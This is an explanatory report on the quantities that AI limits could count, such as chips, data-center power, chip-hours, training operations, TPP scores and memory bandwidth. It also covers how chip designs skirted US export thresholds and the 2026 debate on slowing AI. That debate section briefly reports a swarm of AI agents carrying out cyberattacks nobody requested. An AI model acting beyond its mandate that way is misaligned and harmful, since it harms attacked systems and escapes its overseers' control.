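# Units for Limiting AI: Chips, Data-Center Power, Chip-Hours and Training Operations

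## What an AI limit can count, and the three tests a unit must pass

A unit for limiting AI is the quantity that a treaty or law counts when it sets a ceiling on AI development, as a fishing quota counts tonnes of fish. Governments worry about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its operators' control, but no instrument can measure these dangers directly. Proposals therefore limit a proxy, something countable that goes into building or running the model. The main candidates are the stock of AI chips, the electric power of the data centers that house them, the hours for which the chips work (chip-hours), and the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

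### How chips produce a trained model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. Each is a file of many billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is meaningless. To train a language model, a computer runs text through the network to predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across trillions of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. A bigger network needs more arithmetic for each word, so the total grows with both the size of the network and the amount of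 text.

Developers do this work on AI chips, also called accelerators, which perform many thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the usual standard of comparison, although faster chips have followed. A large training run would take one chip centuries or more, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster. Each chip handles part of the text or part of the network, and the chips continually exchange results so that they all train the same model.

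When training ends, the parameters are a finished file, and running that file to produce answers is called inference. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. But a popular service runs many copies. The paper also cites estimates from Nvidia and from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of the computing load. Those estimates date from 2021, and the split differs between companies. For any limit, it still matters that the same chips can train a new model or serve an old one.

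### Why proposals aim at hardware

Sastry and colleagues also made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. They compared computing power with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw them after publication. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Skilled people are hard to count usefully, and civil liberties rightly restrict how a government may control them.

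Chips are different because they are physical objects. Two users cannot use the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can exclude others by unplugging it. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. In early 2024 the biggest AI clusters held tens of thousands of chips in buildings as large as several football fields, and they needed permits and dozens of megawatts of power. Chips have published specifications, so an inspector who knows the model and number of chips can calculate their computing power. Very few firms can make them, and a single manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so a regulator can start counting at a few firms.

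Measuring capability itself would be more direct, but capability is hard to forecast before a model is trained. According to regularities called scaling laws, a model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as parameters, data and training operations increase, so a developer can forecast roughly how well a planned model will predict text. It is much harder to forecast whether the model will be able to write working attack code, because particular skills can appear abruptly. Some researchers attribute part of this abruptness to scoring, since a mathematics test that gives no credit for near misses will show a jump where partial credit would have shown gradual improvement. Others answer that all-or-nothing success is what matters in practice, and that it is hard to identify beforehand a smooth measure that would predict it. On either view, a new model's skills can be discovered only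 once the model exists, and by then there is a file to copy or steal, so a rule meant to act earlier has to count inputs.

Sastry and colleagues list several of the argument's gaps. An owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. An inspector who finds the building still does not know what the machines inside are computing. Small specialized models may be dangerous even with very little computing power. Sastry and colleagues consider training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and they expect better capability tests to allow more targeted rules in time. They claim that hardware is easier to govern than the alternatives, which is weaker than claiming that it measures danger well.

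### One cluster in four units

Two formulas link the four quantities. The first gives the size of a training run:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Real chips do wait, for data from memory and for results from other chips, and utilization is the share of the peak that they actually reach. The second formula gives the electric power of the site:

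**facility power = number of chips × power per chip with its server share × cooling overhead**

The server share accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and fans that sit in the server with the chip and also draw power. The cooling overhead is the ratio of the whole site's power to the power that reaches the computing equipment (the IT power). A ratio of 1.2 means that cooling and other losses add 20 percent to the IT power.

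A cluster of 10,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, a realistic figure for a large run, performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 90 days are 7.8 million seconds. A single H100 would need almost 2,500 years to do the same work. Sastry and colleagues use Nvidia's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips draw just under 13 megawatts. That is the rated maximum, and servers usually draw somewhat less, so 10 to 13 megawatts is a fair range for the IT power. With a cooling overhead factor of 1.2, the whole site would draw roughly 12 to 15 megawatts.

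| Unit | Kind | Reference cluster | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | capacity | 10,000 H100s | a count |
| IT power | capacity | 10 to 13 MW | 10,000 × 1.0 to 1.275 kW |
| Chip-hours | use | 21.6 million H100-hours | 10,000 × 24 × 90 |
| Training operations | use | about 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million |

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers in 2026. It is a handy example because every other number in the table is proportional to the number of chips.

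Chips and megawatts measure capacity, or what a party could do, while chip-hours and operations measure use, or what it did. An inspector can in principle check capacity on any given day, but use builds up over months, so someone has to keep records of it. Capacity and use can also change independently. If the owner switches the reference cluster off, capacity stays the same and use stops. If the owner doubles the chips to 20,000 and halves the run to 45 days, capacity doubles but chip-hours and operations stay the same. Operations can also rise without more chip-hours. If engineers raise utilization from 40 to 50 percent, they get a quarter more operations from the same chip-hours.

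A cap on capacity limits how fast operations can accumulate but not their eventual total. In a full year at the same utilization, the reference cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, four times the total for the 90-day run. A cap on the operations in each training run, by contrast, lets the stock of chips grow. An owner of 100,000 H100s who decided to break a ban on runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could finish one in nine days. Arms-control specialists call this interval the breakout time, which is how long a party that starts cheating needs to reach the forbidden result with what it already has.

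Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used both kinds of unit. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. The reference cluster would have reached about a third of the first threshold and a tenth of the second.

### Observability, correlation and resistance to gaming

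A unit can be easy to define and still make a bad limit. Three tests help to sort the candidates.

**Observability** is an outside party's ability to determine the quantity accurately enough to catch a violation that matters. The outsider may well distrust the party under inspection, and has only the access that party grants. A doctor who tells a patient to stay under ten drinks a week has picked a number closely tied to the harm, but has to rely on the patient to report the count.

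**Correlation with dangerous capability** is how reliably a higher count goes with a more dangerous model. A limit based on a poor proxy stops harmless projects and lets dangerous ones through. Many landlords, for example, refuse dogs above a certain weight. Anyone with a scale can check the rule, and owners can't easily make a dog lighter, but weight is a poor guide to temper, so the rule admits a small dog that bites and excludes a placid large one. Executive Order 14110 reflected the same problem by setting a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

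**Resistance to gaming** is how well the correlation holds up after people learn what the rule counts and adjust their behavior. A fixed speed camera accurately measures speed, which is closely related to accidents, but drivers who know where the camera is brake in front of it and speed up again afterward. Gaming keeps to the letter of the rule, as when a developer splits one large training project into two runs, each just under a threshold. Hiding chips in an undeclared warehouse is cheating, and the observability test covers whether anyone would notice.

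No unit easily passes all three tests. The quantities that outsiders can see best, such as buildings and power lines, are only loosely related to any particular model. The number of operations in a training run is much more closely related to what the model can do, but it is recorded in the developer's own logs.

### The debate on slowing AI in 2026

As of December 2026, no international cap on any of these quantities exists, but the idea of a slowdown has gained some powerful backers. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks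 that nobody had asked for. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). President Trump rejected it on September 13, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and according to Euronews' *Trump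 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), the two governments remained far apart on common rules.

Few proposals to pace AI specify a unit. Amodei's September plan calls for companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, but does not say how to measure that rate. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, set in days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the wait is 14 days before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Amodei also concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains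 that no one knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. Writers outside the companies have been more specific. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how companies use their computing power, allowing no more than a set share, 15 percent in their example, for research that makes models more capable. Such a rule needs audited reports of what the chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other restriction on AI research needs them too, since a company could always do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* would limit capacity instead, with the United States and China capping the gigawatts of new data centers, and accepts that this is a coarse measure.

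## Turning different chips into one countable unit

Setting a limit on hardware requires adding up chips that run at very different speeds. Nvidia's Rubin chip can perform 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, can perform 296 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. A treaty that allowed each side 10,000 chips would count 10,000 Rubins the same as 10,000 H20s, although the Rubins are 59 times as fast. It would also encourage owners to replace old chips with new ones, since the replacements would use no more of the allowance.

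Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 AI processors and an ordinary processor. A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, and so 72 B200s. When industry sources report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of AI data centers. An inspector who took the phrase to mean superchips would count 100,000 AI processors, or 3.6 million if they took it to mean racks.

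Two conversions are common. Total processing performance (TPP) gives each chip a score based on its speed, and the H100-equivalent divides a chip's speed by that of an Nvidia H100.

### Total processing performance

The US government uses TPP to decide which AI chips need an export license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, started in October 2022 with a looser measure, bits multiplied by trillions of operations per second. Companies complained that they could calculate it in several ways, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with TPP. The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

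**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the product (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. Manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. A data sheet's speed already includes this factor, so calculations that start from that speed should leave the 2 out.

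Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. If the two inputs have different lengths, the longer one counts, and the length of the result doesn't matter. Shorter numbers are less precise, as 3.14 is a less precise value of pi than 3.1415927, but a chip multiplies them faster, typically doing two 8-bit multiplications in the time of one 16-bit multiplication. Multiplying speed by bit length offsets this difference in speed, so a chip scores 4,800 whether it reaches 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

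If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest one counts. The speed is the theoretical peak, and exporters must use the highest value that the manufacturer claims for dense arithmetic. Many chips have a feature called sparsity, which skips some of the multiplications by zero and, according to Nvidia, doubles the speed of standard operations on the H100. The US definition excludes this gain because sparsity works only on networks with zeros in a suitable pattern.

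Many AI chips contain several dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. AMD's MI325X has eight dies for computing, and its score covers all of them. Chips that the maker mounts on one circuit board are also scored together, according to a guide to the 2023 rule from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Two chips that each score 2,500 would then count as a single device of 5,000. When a package has only one die, the finished chip can score less than the bare die did, because manufacturers often disable part of a die during testing and packaging.

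Nvidia lists the standard H100, the SXM version, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity gives 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed, so it gives the same score.

### A mixed fleet in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. It chose this measure because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. A draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, defines one H100-equivalent slightly differently, as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,840. Epoch AI's figure gives a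 TPP of 15,832, and the difference is only rounding.

Suppose an owner declares 1,000 each of Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for the H100 and the newer H200, because they differ mainly in memory. AMD lists the MI325X at 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents per 1,000 chips |
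|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1,000 |
| H200 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1,000 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 150 |
| MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 1,321 |
| **All 4,000 chips** | | | **3,471** |

The 4,000 chips amount to 3,471 H100-equivalents. AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance* rounds the MI325X's speed to 2.6 quadrillion operations per second, which gives the chip a TPP of 20,800 and lowers the total to 3,463. The exact chip model affects the total more than this rounding does. Nvidia also sells a slower version of the H100, the H100 NVL, with a TPP of 13,364. If the owner's 1,000 H100s were NVLs, they would count as 844 H100-equivalents, and the total would drop to about 3,315.

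### Which arithmetic counts

For the four chips in this fleet, the score is the same whether the treaty specifies 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. Some recent chips don't follow this pattern.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 or 3.8 |
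| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 or 200,000 | 4.0, 8.8 or 12.6 |
| AMD MI350X | 36,900 | 36,900 | 36,900 | 2.3 |

The scores for the two Blackwell chips come from Nvidia's published speeds for whole GB200 and GB300 racks, divided by the 72 chips in each. Blackwell Ultra is 50% faster than its predecessor at 4 bits, but its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms. Its score under the US rule therefore rises by 50%, even though a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gains no speed. Rubin departs from the pattern between 16 and 8 bits, where its speed more than quadruples. Nvidia also publishes two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, one for training and a higher one for inference. The higher one would raise its score to 200,000 if it counted as dense arithmetic. AMD's MI350X is also new, but its score is practically the same in all three formats.

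Ignoring bit length when comparing speeds widens the range further. Nvidia describes Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but that compares 4-bit operations on Blackwell Ultra with 8-bit operations on the H100, which has no 4-bit mode. One Blackwell Ultra chip can therefore count as 2.5, 3.8 or 7.5 H100s, depending on the convention.

If a treaty avoided the problem by naming one format, as Epoch AI does for its statistics, chip designers could move speed from that format to another. Nvidia cut Blackwell Ultra's speed on 8-bit whole numbers from 4.5 to 0.3 quadrillion operations per second to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Rubin is also slow at 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, and a treaty that measured only those operations would count a Rubin as about an eighth of an H100. Taking the highest score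 across all formats, as the US rule does, prevents this, but it overstates the training ability of chips whose fastest format is of little use for training.

Mixing figures with and without sparsity can cause a different mistake. If the owner of the mixed fleet used AMD's figure with sparsity for the MI325X and the dense figure for the H100, each MI325X would count as 2.6 H100s instead of 1.3. Halving the figure with sparsity usually corrects this, but not always. For a GB300 rack, Nvidia lists 1,440 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,080 without, so halving would understate the rack's performance by a third.

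### Peak speed and achieved speed

TPP and H100-equivalents both use peak speed, but the share of that speed a chip reaches varies by chip and workload. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's score but runs language models over 20 percent faster, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, because generating text depends heavily on memory. For that work, the 1,000 H20s in the mixed fleet would be worth more than 1,200 H100s, although they count as only 150 H100-equivalents.

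Software also affects achieved speed. Most AI developers have written and tuned their programs for Nvidia's chips, and SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* describes the AMD chip's larger memory and lower rental price as compensation for giving up Nvidia's software. A developer who moves to the MI325X may not get the 32 percent advantage over the H100 that its score implies. This shortfall can shrink as AMD's software improves, even if the chips stay the same.

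A treaty could instead rate chips by their measured speed on an agreed set of tasks. The ratio between two chips would depend on which tasks the parties picked, and it would change with software updates. The chips' owner would also have a reason to run the test badly. Peak speed is a worse guide to performance, but an inspector can look it up, and it stays the same for the life of the chip.

### A fixed reference chip or a current one

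The H100 will look increasingly dated as a reference. Replacing it with a current chip would make the numbers smaller and more familiar, but it would also change what existing limits allow. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents permits a total TPP of about 1.6 billion. If the parties changed the reference to Blackwell Ultra, which has a TPP of 60,000 at 4-bit precision, but kept the number at 100,000, the cap would permit 6 billion.

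The effect of number format on a chip count depends on the reference chip, as a recent estimate of China's chip production shows. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 60,000 to 160,000 Blackwell chips a year, or 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The Hopper figures are 3.79 times the Blackwell figures, which matches Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit score. Using Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit score, the same Hopper figures would convert to 90,000 to 240,000 Blackwells. The Hopper figures would not change, because the H100 has the same score at 8 and 16 bits.

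An old chip with the same score in every format is therefore a better unit than a new one whose score varies. Better still, a treaty could define the unit as a fixed TPP, such as 15,832, and mention the H100 only as an illustration. The choice of unit does not affect a limit expressed as a ratio. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China, limits the total TPP that an exporter ships there to 50 percent of the total for the same product shipped to US customers.

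### Chips designed around a threshold

Chip designers have responded to export controls by designing chips that are almost exactly at the permitted limits. The navies that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, likewise soon built cruisers of almost exactly that tonnage.

The US rule of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded both a performance score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists both figures. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so the company made variants for China, the A800 and H800, that did AI arithmetic at the same speed but exchanged data more slowly. The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second (Guru3D, *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*). The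 sales were legal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training AI models.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed condition and added a test of performance density:

**performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters**

Dropping the link-speed condition was enough to cover the A800 and H800, which score 4,992 and 15,832, above the 4,800 threshold. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips that each scored below that threshold, though Export Compliance Daily reports that officials also expected it to catch the A800 and H800.

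Suppose a designer has a die of 800 square millimeters that scores 6,000 and therefore has a density of 7.5. If the designer splits it into three equal chips, each scores 2,000, well under 4,800, but still has a density of 7.5. The 2023 rule requires a license for any data-center chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92, so it covers all three. If the designer makes four chips instead, each scores 1,500 and needs no license. Shearman &amp; Sterling's *US Clarifies, Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) points out that a silicon wafer has room for only so many dies. Density therefore indicates how much computing power a whole wafer can provide, however the maker cuts it up.

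A chipmaker can also lower a chip's density, its score per square millimeter, by adding area, so the definition has to state which area counts. According to CSET, US officials count all logic dies with modern three-dimensional transistors, including their built-in caches, but exclude separate stacks of memory. Otherwise, a chipmaker could lower the density by packaging more memory with the chip.

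The 2023 rule also created a lighter notification procedure for somewhat weaker data-center chips. It starts at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Within weeks, details emerged of three new Nvidia chips for China that fell just outside these limits. Based on the speeds Tom's Hardware lists, the H20 scores 2,368, below 2,400, and the L2 scores 1,544, below 1,600. The L20 scores 1,912, but its die of about 609 square millimeters gives it a density of 3.1, below the 3.2 threshold for that score.

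Splitting a chip into smaller ones doesn't help evade a cap on a total, because four chips of 1,500 add up to the same 6,000 as the original. But a treaty can't count the processors in every phone and laptop, so it needs a minimum score, which makes chips just below the minimum attractive again. Setting the minimum by density would defeat splitting, but it would also cover small consumer chips made with the same technology. The US rule avoids this by exempting chips that score under 4,800 and that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A treaty that copied the exemption would need an inspector to judge what a chip was designed for. The draft treaty relies on a similar judgment, because it covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and leaves the details to an annex.

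### What a treaty definition has to settle

The draft treaty adopts the TPP formula but omits the US rule that the highest score governs. A country with 100,000 Rubins could declare 404,000 H100-equivalents based on their 16-bit speed, while an inspector using their 8-bit speed would count 884,000. To settle such disputes before anyone counts chips, a treaty needs to name the governing format, require dense speeds, and list the resulting score for each known model in an annex.

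The parties also have to agree on whose figures to use. Manufacturers revise their specifications, and a Chinese-language data sheet from Nvidia lists rounder speeds for the H100, which would give it a TPP of 16,000, about 1 percent more than the speeds on the current product page would. The 2026 export rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm each shipment's specifications, and allows it to test a representative sample. The rule bars the laboratory from having a financial stake in the sale, but a treaty between rivals would need a laboratory that both sides trust.

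Some chips have no reliable public specification. Chinese makers generally publish less detail than Nvidia or AMD. Google publishes peak speeds for its own AI chips, called TPUs, but runs most of them in its own data centers, so outsiders often have to guess which model a data center contains. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mixture of two TPU generations.

US export law already has a method for unknown chips. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that the government has not approved, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that the chip is over the limit. The factory can rebut this by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It may estimate the number by multiplying the area of the die by the most transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter, which tends to overestimate it. A treaty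 could apply the same reasoning to performance. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimeters and a density of about 19.4 TPP per square millimeter. If an inspector found an undocumented chip of 600 square millimeters from a similar manufacturing process, the treaty could presume a TPP of about 11,700 until the owner proved a lower one, which would give owners a reason to disclose the real specification.

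Any formula will eventually need revision. Before TPP, the United States controlled computer exports with a measure called composite theoretical performance, which it replaced in 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure had not kept up with computer design and treated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialized supercomputers. A single government could make that change by issuing a new rule, but the parties to a treaty would all have to agree, and each would know before the vote how the new formula would affect the count of its own chips. They could reduce the temptation to bargain by fixing a review schedule in the treaty and requiring that any new formula leave the H100's score unchanged.

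## Memory capacity and bandwidth as limits beside raw speed

The H20 outperforms the H100 at generating text because of its memory. An AI chip stores a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and must move them into the processor before it can compute with them. Memory capacity, measured in gigabytes, determines how large a model the chip can hold, and memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, determines how fast the data reaches the processor.

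### Operations per byte

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) calculates that the chip must do about 295 operations on each byte it reads to stay fully busy. If the work involves fewer, the processor sits idle part of the time, waiting for data. Above that ratio, arithmetic speed is the limit. The H20 has a much slower processor and slightly faster memory, at 148 trillion operations and 4 trillion bytes per second (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, *StreamRL*, 2025), so it needs only 37 operations per byte to stay fully busy.

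Language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. For every new token, the chip reads all 16 gigabytes and does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, for a total of 16 billion operations, or one per byte.

| Time per token | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 4.8 ms | 4.0 ms |
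| Arithmetic | 0.02 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Most tokens per second | 209 | 250 |

Both processors are idle nearly all the time, and the H20 is 19 percent faster because its memory bandwidth is 19 percent higher. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports a similar lead of 20 percent with few simultaneous users.

The H20 loses its lead when each chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for everyone. With 64 conversations, it does 64 operations for each byte it reads. The H100 is still limited by memory bandwidth and takes 4.8 milliseconds for the whole group. The H20 can do only 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it is now limited by arithmetic and takes 6.9 milliseconds. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 conversations, and with several hundred the H100 would be almost seven times as fast.

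Long conversations reduce the benefit of this sharing. The chip stores intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache, and rereads them for every new token. Suppose each cache takes 4 gigabytes. After loading the 16-gigabyte model, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for 16 conversations, and an H20 with 96 gigabytes has room for 20. Each chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, so the H100 can produce at most 670 tokens per second and the H20 833. The H20 is again faster, by 24 percent, partly because its larger memory holds more conversations.

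### Which work waits on memory

In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, the chip uses each parameter it reads on thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Reading a user's prompt is similar because the whole prompt is available at once, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains. Writing the answer is sequential, and the chip has to wait for data from memory. For the Chinese model Qwen3, writing requires roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading the prompt, according to *FengHuang* (2025). The same paper notes that this division is becoming less clear because many newer models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Each parameter then serves fewer tokens, so memory can start to limit even prompt reading.

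Reinforcement learning mixes both kinds of work. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary text generation, which is limited mostly by memory, while adjusting the parameters is limited by arithmetic speed. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the two stages on different chips in separate data centers and got up to 1.33 times as much training for the same cost. An H20 machine costs about 35 percent as much as one with H800s, the earlier export version of the H100.

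*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, at about equal cost. On mathematics problems, where the model writes long chains of reasoning, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent of the H800s' time. On a game with many short turns, where the model repeatedly had to process a growing history, the H800s took as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time.

Under a cap on arithmetic speed, the six H20s would count as 0.9 H100-equivalents and the two H800s as 2. Per H100-equivalent, the H20s did 2.8 to 4.5 times as much work as the H800s on the mathematics problems. On the game, the H20s did less work in total but still slightly more per H100-equivalent. These results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the ratios could differ for a much larger one.

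### The same fleet counted by bandwidth

The fleet of 4,000 chips that came to 3,471 H100-equivalents by speed comes to many more when measured by memory. Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. AMD lists the MI325X with 256 gigabytes and 6 terabytes per second.

| 1,000 chips of each model | Operations per byte | H100-equivalents by speed | By bandwidth | By capacity |
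|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 295 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| H200 | 206 | 1,000 | 1,433 | 1,763 |
| H20 | 37 | 150 | 1,194 | 1,200 |
| MI325X | 218 | 1,321 | 1,791 | 3,200 |
| **All 4,000 chips** | | **3,471** | **5,418** | **7,163** |

A cap of 4,000 H100-equivalents would permit this fleet if the parties counted speed and prohibit it if they counted bandwidth. The H20s make up 4 percent of the total by speed and 22 percent by bandwidth.

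A cap on speed alone also gives owners a reason to buy chips with a lot of memory. If a treaty allowed the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s, an owner could instead buy almost 6,700 H20s, which would have the same total speed and eight times the bandwidth. At the relative prices Zhong and colleagues list, those H20s would cost a little over twice as much as 1,000 H800s. A government might well pay that if it expected text generation to limit its AI program.

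A cap on bandwidth alone would have the opposite weakness, since a chip designer could add arithmetic without adding bandwidth. From 2012 to 2022, Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. A bandwidth cap set in 2012 would have allowed nearly five times as much 64-bit arithmetic by 2022. A treaty meant to limit both training and generation therefore needs to cap both total arithmetic speed and total memory bandwidth.

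### US export rules that count memory

The US government began to control memory itself in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a license to ship HBM to China if it exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, on this measure:

**memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters**

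Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. Like the performance density limit, it was meant to stop buyers from getting around the control by using a larger number of smaller pieces.

The control covers HBM exported as a separate component but exempts HBM already packaged with a processor, because other rules apply to finished AI chips. Those rules were based on arithmetic speed, however, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM. In April 2025, *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, warned that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. That order equals about 194,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. The institute proposed either making memory bandwidth a criterion for export licenses or restricting every data-center chip packaged with HBM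 that would need a license if exported separately.

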